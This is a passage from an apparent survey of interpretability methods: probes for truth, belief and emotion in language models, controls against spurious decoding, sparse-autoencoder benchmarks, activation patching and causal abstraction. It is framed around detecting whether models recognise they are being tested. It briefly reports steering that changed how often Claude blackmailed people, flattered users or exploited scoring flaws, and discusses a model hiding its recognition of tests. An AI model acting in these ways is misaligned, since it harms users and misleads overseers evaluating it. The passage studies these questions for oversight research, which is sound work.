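- **Use:** the model uses that information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the activations could, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

She offers these as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a definition.

A probe can test for information. If Z is the property and h the activation, the information that h carries about Z is

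I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property beforehand and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the activation. A probe's expected loss, which measures how bad its predictions are, can't be lower than H(Z | h). For a yes-or-no property that holds half the time, H(Z) is 1 bit, so a probe with an expected loss of 0.4 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.6 bits. The activations fail the condition if even the best possible probe could do no better than guess from how common the property is.

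This quantity is defined over many activations. A single activation carries information only relative to a decoding method, which researchers have to learn from other activations. So a claim that a model recognised a test at one point in a transcript always depends on other transcripts.

To illustrate use, Harding imagines BERT, an early language model from Google, filling the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us" and correctly choosing "waves" over "wave". If BERT uses the information that "man" is singular to make this choice, erasing that information should make it less accurate. The map that Arghal and colleagues decoded in their grid study has not met this condition, because patching single layers where they had found the map did not change the model's moves.

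Her example of misrepresentation is a sentence that BERT wrongly classifies as ungrammatical, "John danced waltzes across the room". BERT may have represented "waltzes" as a verb. One could test this by altering the activation so that probes classify the word as a noun, leaving everything else unchanged, and checking whether the judgement improves. Tree rings fail this condition because they cannot misrepresent anything. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies all three conditions to a small network that compares faces. In one case it seems natural to say that part of the network misrepresents two inputs as the same, which may help explain its wrong answer.

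*Representation in large language models* (2025) keeps conditions much like information and use but drops misrepresentation, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself. Even if that is right, asking what would count as an error is still a good way to find out what a state represents. Suppose a state is active during tests and also during high-stakes work for real users. It might misrepresent the real work as a test, or it might correctly represent both as high-stakes. The correlations are the same either way, but if the state leads the model to reason that nobody can get hurt because nothing is real, the first description is much better.

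Harding's proposal is hard to carry out because the intervention must change only the property being tested. An intervention that erases whether a noun is singular might also disrupt the model's analysis of the sentence, and the model would then choose worse for the wrong reason. Ideally, researchers would check the intervention against every probe that could plausibly stand in for the way later layers read the activation, but Harding considers it an open problem which probes those are. Researchers know exactly what arithmetic the later layers perform, but she points out that they can learn very little from it about how the model handles properties such as being a noun. A complete description of a network's arithmetic is therefore not enough to show what the network represents.

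### Representing something as true

To find out whether a model's answer contradicts what the model internally represents as true, researchers need to identify an internal state that resembles a belief. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four conditions for counting a state as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

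Accuracy means that the decoded beliefs are mostly true on subjects where the model should be able to answer correctly. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that were more than 80% accurate on simple statements of common facts, such as "Paris is the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even after the probes had some training on other negated sentences.

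Coherence means that the decoded beliefs fit together. A method should give the same result for "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", and the opposite result for a denial of either. Collin Burns and colleagues trained probes to be coherent without labelling any statements as true, but Herrmann and Levinstein found that these probes also failed on negated statements. Even if a probe's results were coherent, they might reflect something other than the model's beliefs, such as what most Westerners believe, which is also roughly coherent.

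Uniformity requires one decoding method to work across different subjects. A single direction that separated true statements from false ones about both cities and plants would be evidence of uniformity. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the direction can differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein treat this finding as weak evidence against uniformity.

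Finally, the model has to use the state as a belief. For example, a model might recommend taking an umbrella in the rain. If researchers pushed its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and it recommended a newspaper instead, that would be evidence that it uses the state. If it still recommended the umbrella, the state would fail the test, unless the model had also stored the fact somewhere else.

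Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that uniformity is partly for our benefit, and that what counts as uniform depends on the tools available. This is a problem if the aim is objectivity, because a model that tracks truth differently for each subject doesn't acquire beliefs when somebody invents a better probe. They accept that such a model would have beliefs in some sense, though not a single representation of truth. It seems better to treat uniformity as a condition for measuring beliefs on new subjects than for having them. The same applies to accuracy, since a model trained on falsehoods might have mostly wrong beliefs.

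### Belief without an inner state

Many philosophers think a system can believe something without having any identifiable inner state that represents it. Daniel Dennett's version relies on the intentional stance, which means predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. In his view, if the predictions are good enough, the system has those beliefs. Dennett once heard a programmer complain that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This was a useful description of how the program played, although nothing in its code explicitly represented that belief.

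Dispositionalists, such as Eric Schwitzgebel, hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act, speak and react in certain ways. Someone who believes it is raining will tend to take an umbrella, answer "yes" if asked, and be surprised to find the street dry. If either view is correct, a researcher could show that a model believes it is being tested without examining its activations, but she would need to know how it behaves across many situations.

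Herrmann and Levinstein accept that many accounts of belief don't require internal representations. They look inside language models because researchers have unusually good access to a model's internals and much less behaviour to go on than with humans. The second reason is weaker now that companies use models as agents on long tasks. But a model that is good at hiding what it recognises can still mislead anyone who relies on the behaviour they have seen.

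Behaviour can also vary with trivial details of the set-up. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, studied how language models describe themselves, using forty test items and about 90,000 continuations. In models trained as assistants, removing the formatting that marks speaker turns changed the answers more than any rewording of the questions did. She concludes that a trained denial of consciousness is no better evidence than a trained affirmation. A dispositionalist could reply that these models have no settled belief about themselves. That seems right, but finding it out takes tests with many framings. The models were small, with at most 1.4 billion parameters, so larger ones may be more consistent.

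In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) wants to attribute beliefs and goals to AI systems using their internal states as well as their behaviour. These are propositional attitudes, meaning attitudes towards a proposition such as "it is hot outside". Finding out which concepts are active is not enough, because the concepts "kill" and "humans" could both be active whether a model represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". The attitude matters too, because a model might believe that it is in a test or merely suppose so for the sake of argument. The models in AISI's tests may have been merely supposing it when they mentioned a test and then reasoned as if everything were real.

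Chalmers proposes "thought logging" as a long-term goal, with a system that would record a model's most important attitudes as they change. He avoids the question of whether AI systems have minds by using a broad notion of attitude, under which even a thermostat has a goal. A log could also record the mechanism behind each attitude, but he treats this as an optional extension. He accepts that an explanation of a model's algorithm will often predict its behaviour better, but thinks it may not show why the model acted as it did.

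### Whether claims about representation need causal evidence

If using information is part of representing it, then decoding alone can't show that a model represents something. Researchers also need evidence that the information plays a causal role in the model. Chalmers reports that theories of what mental states are about increasingly appeal to both information and use, so this requirement is not unique to Harding's account.

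Harding's account has difficulty with a model that recognises a test but behaves exactly as it would have anyway. She defines use relative to a task, so on her account the model would not represent the test during that task. *Representation in large language models* argues that a general account should avoid making representation relative to tasks. Evaluation awareness illustrates why, since a model that does not act on being tested now might still do so later. A more plausible requirement is that the internal state could affect the model's behaviour under suitable conditions, such as its answer when somebody asks whether it is being tested. This requirement still calls for causal evidence, but the evidence may come from a situation other than the one researchers care about.

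Causal evidence isn't sufficient either. Kevin Meng and colleagues altered a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome and advised people to fly there to see it. But Chalmers notes that the prompt "Rome has a tower called" still did not produce "the Eiffel Tower". The researchers had changed something that affected the model's answers, but its content was narrower than the belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome.

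People can get good evidence of representation without a complete mechanistic explanation. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on moves from the board game Othello and used probes to decode the board from its activations. When they altered the activations so that a square decoded as white instead of black, the network's moves fit the altered board. This is good evidence that the network represents the board, and they didn't need to know how it computes a move from the board to get it. They did need some reason to think that the intervention changed little besides that square, which requires partial knowledge of what else the activations encode.

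Claims about behaviour alone don't require evidence about a model's activations, so AISI could report how often Claude Opus 4.6 picked out the test in paired comparisons without such evidence. But AISI would need causal evidence to say that the model represented a scenario as a test while working on it.

### Emotion concepts in Claude

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied how Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents emotions. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. They averaged the model's activations over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average across all emotions to get a direction they call an emotion vector. They also removed components that varied in emotionally neutral text.

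Anthropic's instructions banned the name of the emotion and its synonyms from the stories, so that the vectors would not simply detect those words. But *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) shows that the remaining words still reveal a lot about the emotion. Barenholtz tried to identify twelve emotions using static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words it tends to appear near. He averaged these vectors over each story, ignoring word order. Given one story about a particular emotion and one about another, his method scored the first higher for that emotion 84% to 88% of the time. Anthropic had not released its stories, so he used stories that a smaller model wrote for a replication.

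Barenholtz's result means that successful decoding could show only that activations carry information about an emotion, as tree rings carry information about a tree's age. The words of a story carry information about the emotion, and the activations of almost any network that processes them will too. Some other tests are harder to explain this way. In one, a user says he feels great after taking Tylenol, and only the dose changes between prompts. In the later layers, the "terrified" vector was more active at 8,000 milligrams than at 1,000.

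The strongest evidence comes from interventions. Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude to choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64 and gave each activity an Elo score, as used to rate chess players. Steering with the "blissful" vector while the model read an activity raised its score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity with an even chance of being picked would have about a 77% chance after the first change and a 15% chance after the second. Across the 35 vectors they tried, those whose activation without steering best predicted Claude's preferences also tended to change those preferences most when used for steering (r = 0.85). Sofroniew and colleagues also report that steering affected how often the model blackmailed people, flattered users or exploited flaws in how a task was scored.

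This is good evidence of a causal role, but Harding's stricter test is whether removing information makes a model worse at a task. That test is hard to apply to preferences, which have no right answer. Adding "hostile" to a description of an activity might also change what the model takes the activity to be.

Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, applies Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions to the study. She finds the evidence strongest for use, but calls it "weak, role-neutral" use, because the evidence doesn't show that the vectors coordinate attention, memory and readiness to act, as an emotion would. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) makes a similar criticism. Both criticisms are good reasons to doubt that Claude has emotions, but they matter less to the claim that it represents emotion concepts. Sofroniew and colleagues say clearly that their results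 don't imply feelings, but their phrase "functional emotions" makes the two claims easy to confuse.

Zare considers coherence partly supported, because similar emotions have similar vectors. That is weak evidence, since Sofroniew and colleagues would expect much the same pattern in simple word vectors. Their experiment on negation is more convincing, because by the later layers the vector for an emotion was close to inactive when a user said he was not feeling it. Zare does not think they have established uniformity, because they showed that the vectors work for different speakers and stories but did not show that they work across topics. This seems slightly harsh, given that the stories covered 100 topics, but nobody has compared the vectors' performance topic by topic.

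According to Zare, accuracy has no direct equivalent for emotions, because there is no fact that an emotion is correct about. An emotion can only be appropriate or inappropriate. That is true if the vectors are Claude's own emotions. But if they represent which emotion fits a character or a passage, they can be inaccurate. In the stories, the right answer is known because the researchers specified the emotion.

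The results fit the second description better. The vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the text at that point, including text Claude is about to write, rather than a lasting state of Claude or anyone else. A high reading for "desperate" therefore doesn't by itself mean that Claude is desperate.

Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a representation of a character's lasting emotional state, by training a probe on dialogues in which characters expressed, hid or didn't mention what they felt. The probe identified the right emotion out of fifteen between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with about 7% for guessing. But when they ran it on a large set of ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little discernible emotional content. They suspected that the probe had learned quirks of its training dialogues, and did not treat it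 as evidence that Claude represents such a state.

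## Decoding a property from activations

A probe can score well above chance and still be untrustworthy, as Anthropic's probe for lasting emotional states was. Much of the evidence about what models represent comes from probes, so interpreting it depends on knowing what a good score shows.

### How a linear probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's activations distinguish true statements from false ones. She labels a few thousand statements as true or false. She then runs each one through the model and records the activation h at a chosen layer, usually at the last token, because by then the model has processed the whole statement. The probe receives only these activations, not the text. Herrmann and Levinstein compare its task to working out from a brain scan alone whether someone believes a claim.

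A linear probe computes the score

s = w·h + b,

where w contains one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. The product w·h means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results. A positive score counts as "true" and a negative one as "false". Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but suppose there were only two, and that training had settled on w = (2, −1) and b = −1. A statement with the activation (3, 1) would score 6 − 1 − 1 = 4, so the probe would classify it as true. One with the activation (1, 2) would score 2 − 2 − 1 = −1, so the probe would classify it as false.

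Training adjusts w and b until the scores fit the labels as well as possible. The researcher then tests the probe on statements she held back. Many papers report the result as an AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect probe gives 1, and a probe that scores every false statement above every true one gives 0.

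A high score on the held-back statements shows that the probe can decode the labels from these activations, for statements like these. The score can't show whether the probe responds to truth or to a cue that accompanies truth in this dataset, because the held-back statements contain the same cue. The probe may also have learned a pattern from the labels instead of reading one the model had already computed. And the model may never use the information. Researchers have controls for the first two problems, but only an intervention can test whether the model uses the information.

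| Control | What the researcher does | Error it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Control task | Trains the same kind of probe on random labels | The probe has memorised answers |
| Untrained network | Trains the probe on activations from a network with random parameters | The information was already in the input |
| Shifted test data | Tests the probe on new wordings or topics | The probe relies on a peculiarity of its training data |
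| Rival property | Tests the probe where the property and a likely cue come apart | The probe tracks the cue |

### Random labels

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) studied probes that read activations from ELMo, an early language model, and label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can succeed at this task only by recognising each word and memorising its arbitrary label.

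A linear probe predicted 97.2% of the real labels correctly and 71.2% of the random ones. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored about the same on the real labels, at 97.3%, but got 92.8% of the random ones right. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's two scores its selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and only 4.5 for the larger one. If a probe can memorise most of an arbitrary mapping from words to labels, its accuracy on real grammatical labels is weak evidence that the model represents grammar. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units lowered accuracy on the random labels to 80.6%, while accuracy on the real labels was still 97.2%.

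However, selectivity depends on the activations as well as the probe. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that this makes the control task rather trivial, since a probe that only memorised each word's label would do best. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when the activations came from a randomly initialised model. So the control score also depends on how easily a probe can identify words from the activations.

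Random labels are most useful as a control when they preserve a shortcut the probe is likely to use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict success on a task from activations at different positions in a model's reasoning. Success was more common at some positions than others, so a probe could have done well by detecting position alone. For the control, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate. All 50 main probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUC for one model and 0.263 for the other. Position therefore can't fully explain the probes' performance, though other cues could still contribute.

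### Untrained networks

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found parts of its brain whose activity predicted the emotional content of the photographs. The analysis had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. If someone tests 1,000 unrelated regions with a 5% false-positive rate, about 50 will appear to be related by chance.

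*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, because many of its methods produce plausible explanations of networks that have learned nothing. It cites experiments from 2018 and 2019 in which probes recovered information with high accuracy from randomised activations. Heap and colleagues found apparently interpretable directions when they trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random parameters. Sutter and colleagues showed that methods for matching a network's parts to the steps of a proposed algorithm can also find matches in random networks.

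The remedy it proposes is to apply the same method to many random networks and compare. If B random networks give scores T<sub>1</sub>, …, T<sub>B</sub> and the trained network gives T, then

p = (1 + the number of random networks scoring at least T) / (B + 1).

A small p means that random networks rarely do as well as the trained one. In one experiment, researchers trained probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using BERT's activations, averaged over each text. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but at no layer did they differ significantly from probes on 100 random versions of BERT. At the usual 5% threshold, this means at least five of the 100 random networks matched or beat the trained one at each layer. Most of the random networks may still have done worse, and the trained network's advantage grew in the later layers.

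For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers did significantly better than the random networks. In a third experiment, the researchers used Pythia-160M, a small language model, to try to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. This time they kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that the model first assigns to each token, and randomised only the later layers. A probe explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates from the embeddings alone, about 38% after the random layers, and somewhat more than 38% after the trained layers.

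These results are less damning than the dead salmon result. A dead fish has no information about the photographs, but even a random network's activations carry traces of the words in a review, as with the emotion stories. Averaging activations over the text also suits a probe that only has to detect which words occur. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes much the same point about parts of speech and recommends reporting how much the trained network adds. In the geography experiment, the embeddings are also learned in training, so a small gain over them shows that the later layers add little. It doesn't show how much the whole model has learned about where places are.

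A random network is therefore a good control for claims that a model has computed a property, but it is less informative when the input already reveals that property. It should be a severe test when the property is truth, because the wording of a statement usually doesn't reveal whether the statement is true.

### Probes for truth

Levinstein and Herrmann criticised the probes that Azaria and Mitchell trained in 2023 to recognise true statements in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. According to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), they argued on empirical and conceptual grounds that existing probes do not generalise and are unlikely to measure what a model believes. Their main empirical evidence was that the probes failed on negated statements.

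Levinstein and Herrmann don't think it is hopeless to look for beliefs in a language model. They argue that critics who say a model can't track truth because it only predicts the next word confuse what a system is for with how it works. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, and tracking the truth helped them achieve it.

The conceptual difficulty is that the labels record which statements are true, whereas the researcher wants to know which ones the model represents as true. The two match wherever the model is right. *The Truth Was Never Gone* describes experiments from 2024 on a model that researchers had fine-tuned to answer truthfully in some contexts and falsely in others. In the truthful contexts, the model's answer was also the correct one, so a probe trained there could have learned to predict either, and its test scores there could not have shown which. When the researchers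 moved the probes to the untruthful contexts, those at middle layers usually predicted the correct answer, while those at later layers sometimes predicted the model's output instead.

Also in 2023, Marks and Tegmark reported directions that separated true from false statements across several datasets, including negated ones. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checked whether wording alone could explain this, using a classifier trained only on the statements' words. On most of the datasets, its accuracy was close to chance. When it was trained on statements about cities and their negations, then tested on negated statements about Spanish translations, it got 50% right. Marks and Tegmark's probes got 96% on the same test with one version of Llama 2 and 99% with a larger one, so they had clearly picked up something other than surface wording.

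The exception is transfer from statements of the form "x is larger than y" to "x is smaller than y". The wording classifier got every statement wrong, presumably because it had learned that large numbers come first in true statements. The probe on the smaller Llama 2 got 7% right, so it may well have learned the same thing. The probe on the larger model got 55% right, hardly better than guessing.

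How well truth probes handle negation depends on the layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple affirmative facts, and from layer 4 onwards they were almost perfect on similar statements. On the negated versions, probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUC of about 0, so they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. The early layers may represent the association between "Paris" and "France" but not yet reflect the "not". Probes from the middle layers generalised well to negation. Levinstein and Herrmann's objection was therefore correct about many probes, but it doesn't show that models lack a representation that handles negation.

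The results on rewording are more mixed. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested three ways of reading truthfulness on four families of models, using statements increasingly unlike the models' training data. According to its subtitle, the representations "rely on superficial resemblance". *The Truth Was Never Gone* cites a 2026 result by Kumar in which a change of style alone reduced the performance of probes on a 27-billion-parameter model to chance.

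*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports the most dramatic drop, in five models fine-tuned on wrong answers. An "honesty direction" had an AUC of at least 0.9997 on the original kind of question but between 0.52 and 0.59 on reworded questions. In the two models with separate figures for each kind of rewording, swapping individual words lowered the AUC about as much as translating the question into another language and back. If the direction had tracked honesty imperfectly, one would expect small changes to lower the AUC less than large ones. It seems more likely that the direction depended on the exact questions. This may not apply to ordinary models, since the fine-tuning could have created the pattern that the direction picks up.

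*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a much better result. Its probes for whether an answer is correct kept an AUC of 0.926 on reworded answers to questions outside their training data. However, the rewording just added phrases such as "To be precise" before the unchanged answer, so the result rules out only a probe that depends on how an answer begins.

Transfer to new topics has gone better. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) trained probes on five types of truth using Llama 3.3 70B, and probes for each type worked well on the others. These probes did not detect sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. A probe trained on another kind of lying had an AUC of 0.28 on the five types of truth. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them. This shows that one direction can fit every dataset, but it doesn't test transfer to new topics because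 the probe was trained on all of them.

When a probe fails on new data, the activations may still contain the information it was trained to detect. *The Truth Was Never Gone* cites work suggesting that a change of context rotates and rescales the truth direction without destroying it. A probe that had learned the old direction would then fail, but one trained on the new data would succeed. This would support the claim that models represent truth, but it wouldn't help someone using a probe in deployment, where there may be no labels to train a new one.

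### Separating one concept from another

Researchers who probe for truth have to guess which rival properties the probe might be tracking. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2026) controlled the rival properties instead. They generated about 383,000 sentences from a grammar that fixed four properties of each sentence: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and topic (news, science, fantasy or other). They could then set how often two properties occurred together, for example by making most of the science sentences positive.

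In one study, researchers trained probes and several kinds of sparse autoencoder on activations from two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. When the properties were unrelated, each probe was accurate on its own property and no better than chance on the others. This shows that probes can separate concepts, at least in simple sentences. The probes' scores stayed high while the correlation between two properties was below about 0.5, but fell above that, as did the scores of most other methods.

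A correlation of 0.5 is not extreme. If half of the prompts in a dataset announce a test, and three quarters of those involve high stakes, compared with a quarter of the rest, the correlation between tests and high stakes is 0.5. Real test prompts could easily involve high stakes more often than that.

Probes did substantially better than sparse autoencoders at recovering the known properties, so Mueller and colleagues recommend probes when researchers know what they are looking for. Most directions in the autoencoders responded to only one property, but each property was spread across many directions. A probe kept improving noticeably until it used at least ten of them. A direction that responds only to positive sentiment is therefore just part of how the autoencoder encodes sentiment, and someone watching that direction alone could miss many cases.

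Mueller and colleagues also steered the models with the autoencoder direction that had the most influence on each property. They divided the change in the intended property by the total change in the unrelated ones. The average ratio was mostly around 0.3, so the side effects added up to roughly three times the intended effect, or about 40% of it for each of the seven to nine other properties. When they steered with two directions together, the combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, so the directions did not interfere with each other. Each direction still had wide side effects, even though the directions had separated the properties cleanly on recorded activations. How selectively a direction responds to a property may therefore be a poor guide to how selectively it changes that property when used for steering.

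### Scoring sparse autoencoders

Nobody knows which directions a sparse autoencoder should find in an ordinary language model, so researchers compare autoencoders using indirect scores, many from a suite called SAEBench. Chanin (2026) checked several of these scores in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* using artificial activations, each made by adding a few of 16,384 known directions. He trained 35 autoencoders on these activations and built a perfect one from the known directions.

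One score, spurious correlation removal, uses a deliberately biased probe, such as one trained on examples in which every doctor is male. The test deletes the autoencoder directions most associated with the irrelevant property and measures how much of the bias disappears. At the test's standard setting, the perfect autoencoder scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. When the test deleted 500 directions, better autoencoders tended to get lower scores, with a rank correlation of −0.64. Another score, targeted probe perturbation, had almost no correlation with true quality at its standard setting. On autoencoders for a real model, this score fell during training whenever the test deleted 50 or more directions. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using either score.

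Sparse probing, which measures how well a probe can recognise a concept from a few autoencoder directions, did track true quality, but it was too easy. In one version nearly every autoencoder scored above 99%, although their average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Chanin also cites work by Korznikov and colleagues in which autoencoders with random features matched trained ones on sparse probing, another instance of the dead-salmon problem.

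If the scores all measure quality, they should also rank autoencoders similarly. Chanin compared the rankings for autoencoders trained on Gemma-2-2B. The average rank correlation between scores was 0.44 among four very different autoencoders but 0.08 among four similar ones. Only seven of 34 scores could reliably distinguish the similar ones, and four of those simply measure how accurately an autoencoder reconstructs activations. Researchers usually compare similar designs, so many reported improvements may be noise.

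The artificial activations are built as sums of a few fixed directions, but a language model's activations may not have this structure. A score that fails in these favourable conditions deserves little trust, and Chanin accepts that one that passes could still fail on a real model.

### Two probes with the same labels

When two probes are both highly accurate, their agreement adds no evidence because it follows from their accuracy. Suppose each probe is right on 98% of the same held-out examples in a yes-or-no task. Each is wrong on only 2%, so they must agree on at least 96%, whatever they have learned. Researchers still sometimes train a second probe, either at another layer or one with a hidden layer, and treat its agreement with the first as confirmation.

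The two probes also share their most likely sources of error. Both can succeed by detecting the announcement of a test, and if some kind of statement is mislabeled, both will learn the mistake. Using a different classifier does rule out some explanations. *Refit the Probe* (2026) repeated an analysis with a probe that had a hidden layer, which scored 0.969, compared with 0.961 for the linear probe. The paper concludes only that its finding did not result from restricting the probe to be linear, and the comparison can't show more than that.

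Two such probes can still be useful on new data, where their accuracy is unknown, because if they disagree, at least one has learned something other than the intended property. Their agreement is little more evidence than a single probe's result unless the second probe was trained with labels from a different source, on examples that don't share the first set's cues. For example, one probe could be trained on announced tests and the other on realistic scenarios with no announcement, labelled by whether the model later acted as if nothing were at stake. Those labels would also contain errors, but there would be less reason to expect the same errors as in the first set.

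## Intervening on a representation

Researchers have three main ways to test whether a model uses the information that a probe finds. Ablation removes a state, for instance by setting a component's output to zero or by deleting the part of an activation that lies along the probe's direction. If the model uses that direction to distinguish tests from ordinary requests, it should then respond to a test as it would to an ordinary request. Steering adds the direction to the model's activations, which should make it treat ordinary requests as tests. Activation patching replaces an activation with one from a run on a different input, and has the advantage that the model computed the inserted value itself.

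### A patching example

A language model that has to continue "After Mary and John reached the shop, John handed a drink to" should answer "Mary", the name that appears only once. The model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the odds between the two tokens. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, report an average difference of about 3.5 in favour of the right name for GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. A difference of that size makes the right name about 33 times as likely as the wrong one.

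A researcher wants to know whether a certain component supplies the model with information about which name is repeated. She runs the model three times and records the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John" each time. The numbers here are invented.

| Run | What the model processes | "Mary" minus "John" |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | The sentence above | 3 |
| Corrupted | The same sentence, but Mary hands over the drink | −2 |
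| Patched | The corrupted sentence, with the component's activation copied from the clean run | 1 |

The share of the effect that the patch restores is

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (1 − (−2)) / (3 − (−2)) = 3/5 = 0.6.

The patch restores 60% of the difference between the two runs, which makes "Mary" about 2.7 times as likely as "John", even though "John" is the correct completion of the input sentence. If patching most other components restored almost none of the difference, the researcher would have reason to think this one matters. The percentages for different components needn't add up to 100, because one component may get its information from another.

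### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

A state is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it, so researchers test necessity by removing the state from a run in which the behaviour occurs. A state is sufficient if putting it into a run that lacks the behaviour brings the behaviour back. The patching example tests sufficiency, and the component is partly sufficient. Sufficiency always depends on the rest of the run, which here still contained both names and everything else the model needs to produce a name.

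A component can be sufficient for a behavior without being necessary for it, and vice versa. Suppose that either of two components can signal which name is repeated. Restoring either one brings back the right answer, so each is sufficient, but ablating only one changes nothing, so neither is necessary. If the model instead needs signals from both, ablating either one ruins the answer and restoring only one doesn't bring it back, so each is necessary but neither is sufficient. Makelov and colleagues cite a real case of this kind, in which backup components that normally do little take over when researchers ablate another component. An ablation that has no effect is therefore weak evidence that a state has no role.

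A specific intervention changes the behaviour related to the property and leaves other behaviour alone, and other changes of the same size don't have the same effect. Cutting the power to a computer stops it playing chess, but that doesn't show that the power supply represents the position on the board. Anthropic tested specificity when it steered Claude Opus 4.6 by comparing the results with those from random directions. Mueller and colleagues tested it by measuring the side effects of steering.

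To support a claim that a model uses a representation of being tested, an intervention must show that its effect comes from that property, since the direction it changes can carry other information too. The representation need not be necessary for the model's behavior, because the model may store the same fact in two places.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a framework for testing a more detailed claim, that a network carries out a particular algorithm. The researcher writes down the algorithm, maps each of its variables to a part of the network, and checks whether changing that part has the same effects as changing the variable in the algorithm.

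In one common test case, a small network receives two pairs of objects. It should answer "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and "no" if they match in only one. A natural algorithm computes whether the first pair matches (L) and whether the second pair matches (R), then answers "yes" if L and R are the same.

Suppose the main input is A, A, B, C. Then L is true and R is false, so the algorithm answers "no". L is false on a second input, D, E, F, F. If we put this value of L into the algorithm's run on the main input, L and R are both false, and the answer becomes "yes". The researcher does the same to the network by copying the part that supposedly holds L from the second run into the first. This swap is called an interchange intervention. If the network also switches to "yes", it has behaved as the algorithm predicts. **Interchange intervention accuracy** is the share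 of such swaps after which the network gives the predicted output.

The test is stricter than checking whether a patch has a large effect, because the algorithm also predicts when a patch should not change the answer, such as when L is true in both runs. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) regard an accuracy of 100% as showing that the algorithm faithfully explains the network under the interventions performed. They report about 85% in earlier work on how the language model Alpaca solves a simple reasoning task, even on inputs unlike those they had used to find the variables. With only two possible answers, guessing would be right about half the time, so 60% would be weak evidence for the algorithm.

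Networks seldom represent a variable in a single neuron. Distributed alignment search can find variables spread across many neurons. It adjusts a direction in the activations until swapping values along it between inputs produces the outputs that the hypothesized algorithm predicts. But because the search selects for directions that produce these outputs, it may find one that the network doesn't normally use.

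### Pathways the network does not normally use

Makelov and colleagues show how this can happen with a network small enough to check by hand. It takes a number x and computes three hidden values, h<sub>1</sub> = x, h<sub>2</sub> = 0 and h<sub>3</sub> = x. Its output is

0 × h<sub>1</sub> + 2 × h<sub>2</sub> + 1 × h<sub>3</sub> = x.

The network copies its input to its output through h<sub>3</sub>. The first value, h<sub>1</sub>, varies with the input but does not affect the output. The second, h<sub>2</sub>, could affect the output but is always 0.

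With an input of 1 the hidden values are (1, 0, 1), and with an input of 5 they are (5, 0, 5). Copying h<sub>3</sub> from the second run into the first changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should. A researcher could instead patch along the direction that combines h<sub>1</sub> and h<sub>2</sub> equally. This sets their sum to 5, its value in the second run, and leaves their difference at 1. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This patch gives the same output as copying h<sub>3</sub>, although the network never uses this route. It works because it transfers variation in h<sub>1</sub> to h<sub>2</sub>, which is normally 0.

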